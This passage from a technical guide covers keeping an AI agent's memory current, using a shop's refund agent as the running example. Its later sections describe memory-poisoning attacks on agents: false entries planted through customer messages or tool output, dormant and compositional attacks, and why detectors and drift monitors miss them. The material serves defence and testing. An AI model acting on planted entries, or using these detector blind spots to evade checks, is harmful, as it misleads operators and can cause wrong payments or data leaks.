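The separate runs show which setting causes which losses. The combined run loses two more payment rules than the separate runs do together, because the recency weight lowers the scores of old rules and the minimum score then excludes them. A person who knows the rules should review all seven, and the agent should attempt the affected cases in the behaviour test before release.

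Shadow retrieval on a frozen memory can't test rules for adding or deleting entries, because those rules change the memory. To test them, the shop can start two copies of the memory from the same past date, replay several months of logged events under the old rules in one and the new rules in the other, and run the probes on both at intervals. The replay will still miss some effects because it contains only what happened under the old rules. In live use, different memories would lead the agent to act differently and then write different entries. After the replay, the shop should let the agent work through a long series of test cases on each copy, storing its own results as it goes.

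## Alarms for stale entries

Entries can go out of date even if nobody changes the index or the retrieval settings. Software can find every stale vector by checking the memory alone for vectors that no longer match their entries' edited text. But a stale fact, one that no longer matches the world, looks just like a current one, so detecting it takes information from outside the entry.

### Stale vectors

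Suppose the shop adds "Gift-card refunds over $50 also need approval" to entry A, but the job that computes vectors fails. The search still compares questions about gift cards with the vector of the old text, so it may miss the new rule.

A content hash reveals when a vector no longer matches its text. When the software computes a vector, it stores a hash of the exact text it embedded, including any title or prefix. A scheduled job later hashes the current text in the same way, and if the two hashes differ, the vector is stale. The job has to compare the new hash with the one stored for the vector, not with one from its last check. Otherwise it would report the gift-card edit once and then report no change, even if the vector was still stale.

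The same check avoids unnecessary work when someone edits a text and then restores it. Zhao and colleagues measured this in CIPBench, a benchmark built from their 8,936 code edits from ten projects. Skipping functions whose text matched the indexed version avoided 49.2% of re-embedding in the aiohttp project, where developers had often changed type annotations and then restored them. In six of the ten projects it avoided less than 3%. Skipping these functions is safe because identical text gives an identical vector, but skipping edits that touched only comments would have missed two of the eight functions in the click project whose edits affected retrieval.

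An operator with a very large corpus may have to choose which changed texts to re-embed first. The operator can't know how far a text's vector will move until the software computes the new one, and the earlier results on these projects showed that this distance doesn't determine whether retrieval changes. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested signals available before re-embedding. They counted a query as harmed if its recall was at least 0.1 lower than after re-embedding everything.

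| Functions re-embedded first | Queries harmed, 30% re-embedded | Queries harmed, 50% re-embedded |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 7.3% | 5.5% |
| Most recently edited | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Most often retrieved | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Most substantive edits in their history | 4.0% | 3.1% |
| Largest vector movement (unknown in practice) | 3.1% | 1.9% |

*Averages over ten projects. Source: Zhao and colleagues.*

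Combining edit history with three other signals did not help. The combination harmed more queries than history alone, by an average of 0.3 percentage points, and the two tied in 12 of 20 comparisons. Zhao and colleagues call them equivalent within a margin of one point, which is fairly wide when the total harm is only three or four points. History probably works well because it roughly reflects how many changes each old vector has missed. In Flask, four edits together moved one function's vector by 0.177, although no single edit moved it by more than 0.112, and a query stopped retrieving the function only after the fourth. A rule that judged each edit separately could have dismissed all four.

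The shop needs no such ranking. With 6,000 entries, it can re-embed every entry whose hash doesn't match.

### Expiry dates and checks at the source

A hash can't reveal a stale fact. If the shop lowers its approval limit from $200 to $100 on 1 June without editing entry A, the hash of A still matches. *RegimeCouncil* (2026) describes the general problem, in which the question and the stored record look the same whether the record is valid or stale, but the two cases call for opposite actions.

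An expiry date is the simplest alarm. If facts of a certain type change at random, on average once every $T$ days, then the chance that an entry is wrong $t$ days after someone last confirmed it is $1 - e^{-t/T}$. To keep this chance below $r$, the operator has to check the entry again after

$$t = -T\ln(1-r)$$

days. The table uses a limit of 5%.

| Type of fact | Average time between changes | Check again after |
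|---|---|---|
| Warehouse address | 10 years | 187 days |
| Refund limit | 1 year | 19 days |
| Stock level | 1 day | 74 minutes |

*Invented rates of change.*

After 19 days, 95% of refund limits would still be correct. Expiry should therefore trigger a check rather than deletion, unless the end date is known in advance, as with a Christmas returns policy.

Sorting facts into types is unreliable. In *Ground Truth First* (2026), a test of long-term agent memory, the system put 120 of 161 facts in the expected class for how changeable they are. In one failure, it filed a permanent allergy under the user's current state of health, and an entry about a passing cold then replaced it.

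When an entry is copied from a document or database, the software can detect later changes to the source in two ways, according to the engineering blog tianpan.co (2026). The memory can store the source's version number with each entry and compare it with the current version whenever the agent reads the entry. If the versions differ, the software refreshes the entry or adds a warning. Alternatively, the source system can send a notification of each change, and the memory marks the affected entries for a refresh.

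If the shop instead checks its policy document once a day, a change goes unnoticed for 12 hours on average. Announcements are faster, but one lost message can leave an entry stale indefinitely, so a daily check is still worth having. If the shop hashes only the passage about approval limits, correcting a typo elsewhere won't set off an alarm. None of this helps if a manager changes the rule in a meeting and doesn't update the document.

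*RegimeCouncil* instead learns from outcomes. It decides whether to use a record based on either the latest result for that fact or recent results across all facts. This would be slow for the shop, because evidence that a refund was wrong can take weeks to arrive.

### Contradiction checks on new entries

The agent may also be told about a change. Suppose a supervisor tells it on 3 June that refunds over $100 now need approval. Before storing this, the software can look for older entries on the same subject, find A, and decide whether it conflicts with the new information. *FadeMem* (2026) uses vector similarity to find the older entries and a language model to decide whether each one is compatible with the new entry, contradicts it, contains it, or is contained in it.

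Similarity alone can't identify a contradiction. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, measured an average cosine similarity of 0.80 between facts and 32 restatements of them, and 0.81 between facts and 22 contradictions. Replacing "$200" with "$100" changes less of the sentence than rephrasing it does. These averages are better evidence than the AUC of 0.59 that the abstract gives for telling restatements from contradictions, because according to the results section, that figure comes from separating restatements from all other pairs, including new facts.

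Sometimes nothing shows which of two conflicting entries is right. *MoM* (2026) tested 140 such cases, each with two reports that placed an object in different locations and a later check that settled the question. The MoM system marked both reports as contested and then recorded the result of the check, after which 97.9% of its answers were correct. A memory that kept the raw reports detected the conflict in 96.4% of cases but often failed to settle it, with only 57.1% of answers correct after the check.

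### Invalidation through recorded dependencies

A change can also invalidate entries that don't mention it. Suppose the agent once inferred from entry A that "headphones cost less than $200, so their refunds don't need a supervisor", and stored that as a note. The new limit makes the note wrong too, but a search for entries that conflict with the new limit might not return a note about headphones.

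Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, handle this by following recorded links between memories. A language model first compares the new evidence with the stored entries and marks A as superseded. The software then follows the links from A. The headphone note, which A supports, becomes "needs verification", so it ranks lower. A past decision that used the note becomes "historical only". Entries not linked to A stay active, even if their wording resembles A's. Before the agent answers, another model call checks whether the question assumes a superseded fact and, if so, adds a correction to the prompt.

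The PACMI benchmark has 100 cases in five domains, including personal profiles and finance. Each case has six stored memories, one piece of new evidence and three questions.

| Method | Current state | Question assumes the old fact | Past state | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 95% | 28% | 100% | 74% |
| Language model rewrites old entries | 100% | 47% | 42% | 63% |
| Linked notes without validity marks | 100% | 71% | 100% | 90% |
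| PACMI | 100% | 97% | 100% | 99% |

*Share of correct answers. Source: Wang and colleagues.*

Most of PACMI's advantage came from checking the question's assumptions. Without that check, errors on questions that assumed the old fact rose from 3 to 50 out of 100. Without the step that passes invalidation along the links, total errors rose from 3 to 11 out of 300, which could be due to chance (p = 0.057). This step had little opportunity to help because the cases were so small that the five entries delivered to the model nearly always included the new evidence.

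Wang and colleagues also gave PACMI the links, which followed the same pattern in every case. They describe extracting links from ordinary text as an unsolved problem. The shop's decision log could provide some links, since it records which entries the agent had received when it wrote a note. But agents ignore much of what they receive, so many of these links would be false, which is a reason to mark linked entries for checking rather than remove them automatically.

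### Whether agents notice that a fact has ended

A stored fact often stops being true without anyone saying so. A user who cycles to work might later mention a broken leg, and an assistant should then stop suggesting cycle routes. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 400 scenarios, each with an early statement and a later one that invalidates it without openly contradicting it. In some scenarios both statements concern the same thing, such as where the user lives, while in others a change in one thing affects another, as with the broken leg. The two statements appear in separate conversations, placed among unrelated ones in histories of up to 150,000 tokens.

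Each scenario has three questions. The direct question is whether the user still cycles to work. The misleading question assumes that they do: "Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?" The practical question is a request for a commuting plan, without mentioning cycling or the injury.

| System | Direct | Misleading | Practical | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
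| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

*Share of correct answers, averaged over both kinds of scenario. Calculated from figures by Chao and colleagues.*

A model can thus identify a fact as out of date when asked directly and still answer a question that assumes the fact as if it were current. So asking the shop's agent directly about the limit is a poor substitute for giving it a request that it has to act on.

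The failure can start while a system is building its memory. LightMem, a memory system, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct and misleading questions. While building the memory, it had also found the old evidence beside the new in 60.5% of cases, but it marked only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update, so both versions stayed in memory as if they were equally valid.

Chao and colleagues built CUPMem as a possible remedy. When new information arrives, a language model decides whether each related entry should stay active, become stale, be replaced or be marked as unknown. CUPMem also searches for entries about other things that the change may affect. It did much better on misleading questions but remained well behind Gemini 3.1 Pro on practical ones.

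Language models wrote the scenarios behind these scores and people reviewed them, but some of the conflicts are debatable. In one, the user finds a bark scorpion in a boot, which is supposed to show that they no longer live in Portland, but they could be on holiday. The best models tested date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

A model can give an obsolete answer even when it also has the updated fact and has been told how to tell which is newer. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) gave two models numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replaced lower ones. The models answered 74 questions, each with two different sets of four statements. The first set had the latest fact and three unrelated statements, and the second replaced one of the unrelated statements with the obsolete version of the fact. Qwen2.5-7B answered every question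 correctly with the first set but only 44.6% with the second. Qwen3-14B fell from 100% to 87.8%. The two models made 50 errors in total with the second set, and in all of them they gave the obsolete answer.

The effect may be weaker for an approval limit, because a model has no prior knowledge of the shop's rules. The updates in this test were invented and contradicted common knowledge (one credited *The Marriage of Figaro* to Thomas Kyd), so the models may have favored the old facts because they had learned them in training. Both models are also fairly small. Still, the result is a reason to keep superseded entries out of the model's input when the question is about the present.

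### A language model or a fixed rule

Researchers disagree about whether a language model should judge which version of a fact is current, and Yadav argues for a fixed rule instead. His system, MemStrata, splits a fact into a subject, a relation and a value, such as "refunds, approval limit, $200". When a new fact has the same subject and relation but a different value, the software marks the old one as no longer current without using a model. On four sets of changed software facts, accuracy was 95% to 100% with this rule and 20% to 47% with ordinary vector search. When the model had to answer, it gave the old value 15% to 40% of the time with ordinary search.

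The comparison is uneven, though, because the texts contained no dates, so a model that received both versions could not tell which was newer. Each set had only 20 to 30 scenarios written from templates, and Yadav develops the system he tested.

A rule that always prefers the newest entry can also be wrong. *MemTxn* (2026) acknowledges that such a rule chooses entries by date and does not establish what is true. If someone uploads an old copy of the refund policy on 10 June, its $200 limit becomes the newest entry.

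*LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo et al., 2026) reduces this risk by ranking sources. A language model extracts facts, and fixed rules then choose the current value. A new value replaces the old one only if its source is at least as trusted. Otherwise the software stores the new value as disputed and never shows it to the agent. On simulated coding sessions not used in development, a version that also searched past conversations answered 91.1% of questions correctly, compared with 83.3% when the model received the whole history. On a public benchmark, both scored 74.8%, but LEDGER sent the model only 1% as much text.

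The ranking has to suit the setting. LEDGER ranks users above documents, which makes sense for a programmer describing their own project. In the shop, the user is a customer, who could raise the approval limit under this ranking by stating a higher one. LEDGER can also keep an outdated statement by a user, because a new and correct document can't replace it.

The rule also depends on the model's extraction. If the model files one fact under "inventory" and its update under "inventory-service", the rule detects no conflict. Such a rule also can't connect a broken leg with cycling, because the two have different subjects. Looking for opposing words doesn't solve that. In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026), a detector that looked for opposing words found only 18.1% of the memories that contained conflicts.

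A design that combines rules with a language model seems best for the refund agent. *LatticeMind* (2026) first compares the evidence and dates of conflicting claims and uses a language model only to break ties. The shop could let a rule update the approval limit, since the limit has one official source and one value at a time. For less direct conflicts, a model could mark an entry for checking but not be allowed to remove it.

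### The cost of dropping a current entry

If an alarm flags too many entries as stale, the agent loses facts that are still true. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (Vinayaka, 2026) measured this damage on synthetic memories in which every entry had a known status. With correct labels, dropping outdated entries raised the accuracy of three models by 17.5 to 23.4 percentage points. When Vinayaka replaced half of the labels with random wrong ones, dropping entries lowered accuracy by about 18 points.

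Wrongly dropping a current fact did more harm than wrongly keeping an old one. In a test of 150 questions with a 20% error rate, filtering still gained 18.0 points when the only errors were old facts kept, but 4.7 points when the only errors were current facts dropped. Keeping every entry and adding labels could also lower accuracy. At the highest error rate, misleading labels lowered one model's accuracy by 11.8 points.

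Which error is worse depends on what the agent does without the entry. Let $p$ be the probability that an entry is stale, $c_{\text{keep}}$ the loss from using a stale entry, and $c_{\text{drop}}$ the loss from withholding a current one. Withholding the entry is better on average if $p\,c_{\text{keep}} > (1-p)\,c_{\text{drop}}$, which means

$$p > \frac{c_{\text{drop}}}{c_{\text{drop}} + c_{\text{keep}}}.$$

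If the refund agent passes a request to a supervisor whenever it has no rule, withholding a current entry costs $6 of staff time, while using a stale one could cost $150. The shop should then withhold an entry once the probability that it is stale exceeds about 4%. If the agent guesses instead, withholding a current entry could cost as much as $150, and the threshold rises to 50%.

### Superseded entries and questions about the past

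A system can withhold an entry without deleting it. If a customer complains in July about a refund requested on 20 May, when the limit was still $200, the agent needs entry A. In the PACMI test, letting a language model rewrite old entries reduced accuracy on questions about the past to 42%, because the old values were gone. The shop made a similar mistake when it deleted entry B. Marking B as superseded and filtering it out of ordinary searches would have stopped the wrong approvals and kept the record.

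The record should separate when a rule applied from when the memory stored it. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) calls these valid time and transaction time, and the system it describes closes old versions without removing them.

| Entry | Applies from | Applies until | Recorded in memory | Marked as superseded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: $200 limit | 1 January | 1 June | 5 January | 2 June |
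| New rule: $100 limit | 1 June | | 2 June | |

*Invented dates.*

If the agent approved a $150 refund on the afternoon of 1 June, we can tell from the table that the approval broke the rule in force but followed the only rule in the memory. LEDGER couldn't make this distinction, because it uses the time of the message that reports a change as the time of the change itself.

The model should see old entries only when the question is about the past, and the entries should include their dates. Their format can also matter. In *Ground Truth First*, the model correctly answered 79 of 81 questions about past values when the current entry included the previous value. It answered 72 correctly when the old versions appeared as separate dated records, apparently because the outdated values were back in its view.

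### A freshness probe for the refund limit

A freshness probe changes a fact at a known time and measures how long the agent takes to start using the new value. The shop can run one on a copy of its systems. For example, it can lower the limit in the policy document at 09:00 on 1 June and send the same requests every hour, before and after the change.

| Request | Correct before | Correct after | What an error after the change suggests |
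|---|---|---|---|
| "What is the approval limit?" | $200 | $100 | The new rule has not reached the agent |
| A $150 refund for headphones | Approve | Escalate | The agent doesn't apply the new rule |
| The same refund, with the claim that refunds under $200 need no supervisor | Approve | Escalate | The agent accepts an outdated assumption |
| "What was the limit on 20 May?" | $200 | $200 | The memory lost the old rule |
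| An $80 refund | Approve | Approve | The update removed or changed too much |

The last two rows matter because an agent that escalated every refund and forgot every old rule would otherwise look perfectly up to date.

Suppose the probe gives these results.

| Event | Time | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| The policy document changes | 1 June, 09:00 | 0 hours |
| The daily source check adds the new rule and marks A as superseded | 2 June, 00:00 | 15 hours |
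| The agent first gives the limit as $100 | 2 June, 01:00 | 16 hours |
| A member of staff corrects the headphone note | 2 June, 14:00 | 29 hours |
| The agent first escalates the $150 refund | 2 June, 15:00 | 30 hours |

*Invented results.*

The agent could state the new limit 14 hours before it started applying it, because the request for headphones still retrieved the old note. A probe that tested only whether the agent could state the limit would have reported a delay of 16 hours instead of 30. At eight such refunds a day, a 30-hour delay means about ten payments without the required approval. More frequent source checks would remove some of the delay, but the rest is the time someone took to review the note.

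Hourly requests measure the delay only to within an hour. Since the agent's answers vary, the shop should count the change as followed only after several correct runs in a row, and date it from the first of those runs. It should also repeat the test with other rules and look at the longest delay as well as the median. If the agent still hasn't followed a change when the test ends, the shop should record the delay as longer than the test, because leaving that case out would make the delays look shorter than they are.

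In a second version of the test, the limit changes but nobody updates the document. The source check finds nothing, so the agent keeps approving $150 refunds until the entry expires and someone asks whether the rule still holds. With a 19-day expiry, it could make about 150 wrong payments. The shop could shorten the expiry period, but it would be cheaper to require that every new limit go into the policy document before it takes effect.

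## Probing for poisoned memories

A planted entry can pass every check for staleness. Its vector matches its text, its date is recent, and it may not contradict anything else in memory. Finding it requires checking where entries came from, which queries retrieve them, and what the agent does after reading them.

Memory poisoning leaves traces at three points. False text first enters memory through material the agent handles in its ordinary work, such as a user's message, a web page or a tool's output. The entry can then stay there for months. When a later query matches it, the agent retrieves the entry and acts on it. The attacker needs no access to the memory and takes no part in the later conversation.

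Ordinary companies already try to plant memories in AI assistants. In February 2026, Microsoft reported over 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, which its security researchers found in links from 60 days of email traffic. The links, often behind buttons that offered an AI summary of a page, opened the user's AI assistant with a request already filled in. The request was to summarize the page and also to remember the company, for example as a trusted source. Microsoft counted attempts, and says their success varied between assistants and over time.

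Microsoft recommends searching email, chat and click records for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". A match means someone may have been exposed, so the next step is to look at that person's stored memories. The search can't find instructions hidden in a document, or links that use other words.

### From storage to action

A false text can be stored in memory without affecting anything. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed planted texts through five memory systems. An agent worked through long series of office, travel, banking and chat tasks, and a tool result in the first task contained the attacker's instructions. The table shows the hardest setting for the attacker, in which the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations.

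| Memory system | Text stored | Text retrieved in later tasks | Later tasks affected | Runs with at least one affected task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.6% | 38.0% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 5.3% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 96.0% | 7.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 47.6% | 19.4% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 96.8% | 44.2% | 5.3% | 45.2% |

*Source: Yang and colleagues.*

The earlier conversations weakened the attack by competing with the planted text for places in the retrieval results. Without those conversations, retrieval in Letta had returned the planted text in 55.7% of later tasks. But a small effect per task adds up over a run, and almost half of the runs with Memora included at least one task in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

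Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, found an even sharper effect in an agent that answers questions from hospital records. The attack tried to make the agent return one patient's data when asked about another. When the agent's memory was empty, the attack succeeded in 62% of trials on GPT-4o-mini and 52.9% on Llama 3.1 8B. With six legitimate memories in place, two of them about the patient in question, the success rates fell to 6.7% and 0%. The agent received three memories per question in those trials, and when it received ten, the rates rose to 38% and 27%.

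The hospital trials used one pair of patients and two small, older models, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. The trials still suggest that testing on an empty memory exaggerates the danger, so an operator should test on a copy of the agent's real memory. They also suggest that the most exposed topics are those with few legitimate entries, such as approval limits, on which the refund agent has only one entry.

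### Why drift monitors miss a planted entry

Suppose a customer's message leads the refund agent to store entry P, which falsely states that refunds on one brand of headphones need no supervisor. P affects one query in 1,000. It adds one vector to a memory of 6,000, so a test on the distribution of vectors will not detect it. Even if P changes the agent's action on every query it affects, excess answer churn rises by only 0.1 percentage points. The manifest and the content hash still match, because the software embedded P correctly. If P was already in memory when the shop recorded its baseline, comparing later results with that baseline shows no change.

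Task success is also an unreliable sign of poisoning. Yang and colleagues report that agents with well-filled memories still completed most of their tasks after poisoning. In shorter series without the earlier conversations, switching to a more effective version of the attack lowered task success from 72% to 61% with A-MEM but raised it from 66% to 74% with Memora.

Random probe queries will probably miss P as well. As with any rare change, $n$ independent random probes all miss an entry that affects a fraction $f$ of queries with probability $(1-f)^n$. For $f = 0.001$ and 200 probes, that is

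$$0.999^{200} \approx 0.82.$$

To have a 95% chance of at least one hit, the shop needs $(1-f)^n \le 0.05$, which gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995.$$

A useful shortcut is $n \approx 3/f$. Running the same 200 probes every day doesn't improve the odds of finding P, because probes that miss it today will miss it tomorrow. If the shop drew 200 new queries a day, it would reach 3,000 in 15 days.

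### Aiming probes at consequential topics

An attacker who wants money from the refund agent has to affect queries about refunds. Suppose refunds above the approval limit make up 2% of all queries, and every query that P affects is among them. P then affects $0.001/0.02 = 5\%$ of the queries on that topic, so 59 probes drawn from it give a 95% chance of a hit. That is about one-fiftieth of the number needed when probes are drawn at random from all queries.

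| Probes | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|
| 200 at random | 18% |
| 3,000 at random | 95% |
| 60 on refunds above the limit | 95% |
| 200 spread evenly over four topics, including that one | 92% |
| 200 on topics that P does not affect | 0% |

*Calculated for an entry that affects one query in 1,000.*

The last row shows the risk of aiming probes at chosen topics. The shop should choose topics by what an attacker could gain, such as payments, changes of address and personal data, and keep some probes random to catch attacks nobody foresaw. Sixty random probes would probably reveal an entry as broad as the ones Yang and colleagues planted in Memora, which affected about 5% of later tasks.

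Experiments support aiming probes by topic. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) placed false memories among ordinary ones and had a language model choose which to retrieve. Across six assistant models, queries related to the attacker's goal retrieved the false memory 90% to 98% of the time, compared with 3% to 18% for unrelated queries. Once retrieved, the memory influenced 42% to 89% of related sessions and at most 17% of unrelated ones.

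A probe that runs the whole agent therefore has to be repeated. If the agent acts on a delivered entry 42% of the time, six independent runs give a 96% chance of seeing it do so at least once. Some planted entries affect the agent only in particular circumstances, so the shop should also vary the date, amount, product and type of customer within each topic.

A probe that retrieves P is useful only if a person or an automated check identifies P as false. The shop can combine several kinds of test to do this.

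| Test | Input | Output | Likely false alarms | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check at writing time | A new text and its source | Store, hold or reject | True but surprising updates | Texts that look ordinary by themselves |
| Provenance rule | An entry's recorded source and its topic | Entries from sources that may not supply that topic | Genuine corrections that arrive by an unusual route | False text in a trusted source |
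| Retrieval pattern | Logged queries and their results | Entries that come up too often or for unrelated queries | General entries that many queries need | Narrow entries that wait for a rare query |
| Paired runs | A task and a suspect entry | Change in action when the entry is absent | Legitimate entries that matter | Copies, and circumstances that nobody tested |
| Known test entries | Harmless entries planted by the operator | Share that the monitors catch | Staff mistaking a test for an attack | Attacks unlike the test entries |
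| Activation classifier | A model's internal values as it reads a text | Score for a likely attack | Harmless documents that contain instructions | Models whose internal values the operator can't see |

### Checks at writing time

A false entry is easiest to stop before the agent stores it. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares a dozen defences on 1,227 cases and ten language models. The cases have three levels of difficulty. In a direct attack, one record is harmful as written. In a compositional attack, several records look harmless separately and mislead the agent only when it retrieves them together. In a dormant attack, a record has no effect until a certain situation arises, such as the preparation of a monthly report.

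| Defence | Correct answers without an attack | Direct | Compositional | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check at writing time | 93.7% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Language model judges each new record | 93.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Filter for unusual records | 94.0% | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% |
| Retrieval weighted by source reliability | 94.0% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
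| Several methods combined | 93.8% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

*The last three columns show how often the agent gave the attacker's answer. Source: Gao and colleagues.*

The consistency check prevented about 90% of the successful direct attacks but only 56% of the compositional and 64% of the dormant ones, probably because it examines each record without the others that retrieval will later return with it. The language model judge, however, prevented roughly three-quarters of both the direct and the dormant attacks, so a good judge can apparently detect some conditional instructions in advance.

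All but one of the defences lowered accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points when there was no attack. The exception was a filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns a low probability. Before Gao and colleagues adapted it to their data, it cut correct answers to 61.3% and barely reduced the attacks. Accuracy is only an indirect measure of false alarms, because an agent can answer a test question correctly even if a filter has discarded entries the agent would need for other questions.

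Because planted entries are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it flags few harmless texts. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, tested four detectors built for prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a model reads. The best of them, PromptArmor, caught 67.7% of memory attacks and flagged 1% of harmless texts. If one text in 1,000 is an attack, then in 100,000 texts PromptArmor would catch about 68 of the 100 attacks and raise 999 false alarms, so only about 6% of its alarms would be real. Another detector, DataFilter, caught 23% of attacks and flagged 53.3% of harmless texts.

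These detectors look for commands, but a false statement may not contain one. PromptArmor caught 84.4% of attacks with explicit signals but only 42.5% of those that resembled ordinary facts or records of past work. Adapting three of the detectors to memory attacks modestly improved two of them and made PromptArmor slightly worse. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) reports that PromptArmor, using a different language model, detected 85% of attacks worded as orders but only 6% of those worded as facts or polite requests.

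Torres and colleagues propose a stricter check called AM-Sentry. At its middle setting, a language model rates each candidate entry from 0 to 1 for future usefulness $u$, reliability $r$, how clearly its origin is known $o$, and type $t$, where an instruction scores 1 and a fact scores 0. Ordinary code then admits the entry only if

$$0.6u + 0.4r > 0.4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad t(1-o) < 0.6.$$

An instruction in an email from an unknown sender has $t = 1$ and $o = 0.2$, so it scores 0.8 on the second test and fails. But anything the model classes as a fact scores 0 on that test, whatever its origin. This probably partly explains why the middle setting, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, still admitted 70% to 84% of the planted texts.

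The strictest setting uses a seven-point checklist and a second judge that looks for signs that the text has manipulated the first. It admitted 15% of planted texts on average with three of the models, but 77% with the small Llama 3.1 8B. Torres and colleagues also added a screen that reviews entries again at retrieval. With both defenses, under 12% of attacks succeeded on the three stronger models and 20% on Llama, whereas undefended agents that stored the planted text acted on it about 60% of the time. The measured drop in answer quality was small. For one memory system, a score for how closely answers matched the reference fell by 0.01 to 0.04 with some models. The test simulated a five-day working week, which is too short to show what an agent loses by rejecting useful entries for months.

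An operator can also let the agent store less. Dash and colleagues attacked two agents that used the same language model. Hermes, which saves material freely, stored 66.7% of the planted instructions, while the more selective OpenClaw stored 34.3%. The difference was largest for false facts without any command, of which Hermes stored 64.5% and OpenClaw 8.3%. Dash and colleagues did not measure how much useful material OpenClaw missed.

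### Provenance and trust scores

A provenance rule tests entries by who supplied them, regardless of how plausible they sound. The shop could accept approval rules only from its policy document and let customers supply facts about their own orders. A daily query would then list every entry about approvals that came from anywhere else. The list would include P, because it came from a customer's message. However, a genuine correction from a supervisor would have to wait until someone updates the document.

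Such rules are stricter than weighting retrieval by source reliability, which did little against direct and dormant attacks in tests by Gao and colleagues. Dash and colleagues recommend recording each entry's origin and isolating untrusted sources, but they don't test a strict rule, and neither do the other benchmarks. Such a rule depends on software recording the source, because a language model that reads several texts at once can't reliably identify which one a claim came from.

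The rule also has to cover later entries based on a claim. When the refund agent approves a payment because of P and stores a note about it, the agent is recorded as the note's author. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, 18% to 40% of the tasks that retrieved planted material received at least some of it from entries written or altered after the original attack. With the more effective version of the attack, the share was 37% to 63%. A new entry should therefore inherit the least trusted source among the texts the agent had received when it wrote the entry. Agents often ignore what they receive, so this will mark many harmless notes as untrusted. It makes more sense to bar those notes from setting rules than to delete them.

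A similar approach gives each entry a numerical trust score. Sunil and colleagues tested a system that started with a language model's assessment of each entry, adjusted it for suspicious patterns and other checks, and stored only entries with high scores. With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones, which prevented poisoning but left the agent with no memory. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, each with the maximum score of 1.0, and 54 of those 82 were poisoned. A second filter at retrieval would have removed none of the poisoned entries, because it used the same scores.

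The model's confidence was evidently a poor guide to whether a text was safe. The system also lowers trust as entries age, which would penalise the shop's January approval rule but barely affect P, which was stored yesterday. A trust score is more useful if it comes from facts that the attacker can't write, such as the login that supplied the text, and if the operator tests the score on known good and bad entries before using it.

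### Unusual retrieval patterns

Some planted entries can be detected because they come up too often. An attacker who doesn't know how customers will phrase their requests has a reason to write an entry that matches many of them. The shop can sort its logged queries by topic and count how many topics each entry comes up for. Most entries about refunds should come up for refund queries and little else, so one that also comes up for questions about delivery and passwords is worth checking.

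None of the benchmarks described here measures how well this works, and it will probably be only moderately successful. Some harmless entries, such as the shop's opening hours or a note on tone, are relevant to many topics. With 6,000 entries, even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per entry would mean about six false alarms each time the check runs. Comparing each entry with others of the same type and age should reduce false alarms.

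Retrieval counts will miss poisoned entries that affect only a few queries. In the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, unrelated queries rarely retrieved the planted memory, just as they rarely retrieve an ordinary entry. P affects one query in 1,000, and a legitimate note about that brand of headphones could have the same count. Gao and colleagues tested a filter for unusual records that doesn't use retrieval counts. It had a similar weakness, and dormant attacks still succeeded in 54.1% of cases.

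### Paired runs with and without a suspect entry

If another test has flagged an entry, the shop can check whether it matters by running the same task once with the entry and once without. Gao and colleagues did this for attacks that had succeeded. Removing the planted record restored the correct answer in 95.7% of direct cases and 92.2% of dormant ones. For compositional attacks, removing all the planted records together restored it in 88.9% of cases.

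They define the influence of entry $i$ as the distance between the response $r$ with all entries and the response $r_{-i}$ without that one:

$$\Delta_i = d(r, r_{-i})$$

For two entries, they compare the separate effects with the effect of removing both:

$$\Omega_{ij} = \Delta_i + \Delta_j - d(r, r_{-ij})$$

If the distance is 1 when the action changes and 0 when it doesn't, there are three simple cases.

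| Role of the two entries | $\Delta_i$ | $\Delta_j$ | Effect of removing both | $\Omega_{ij}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first matters | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The attack needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The last case can be misleading. If the agent has written its own copy of P, removing only one of the two changes nothing, so testing entries one at a time would wrongly clear both. The shop should therefore remove suspect entries together with anything derived from them or closely similar to them. Testing every pair is possible for a small retrieved set, but even ten entries form 45 pairs.

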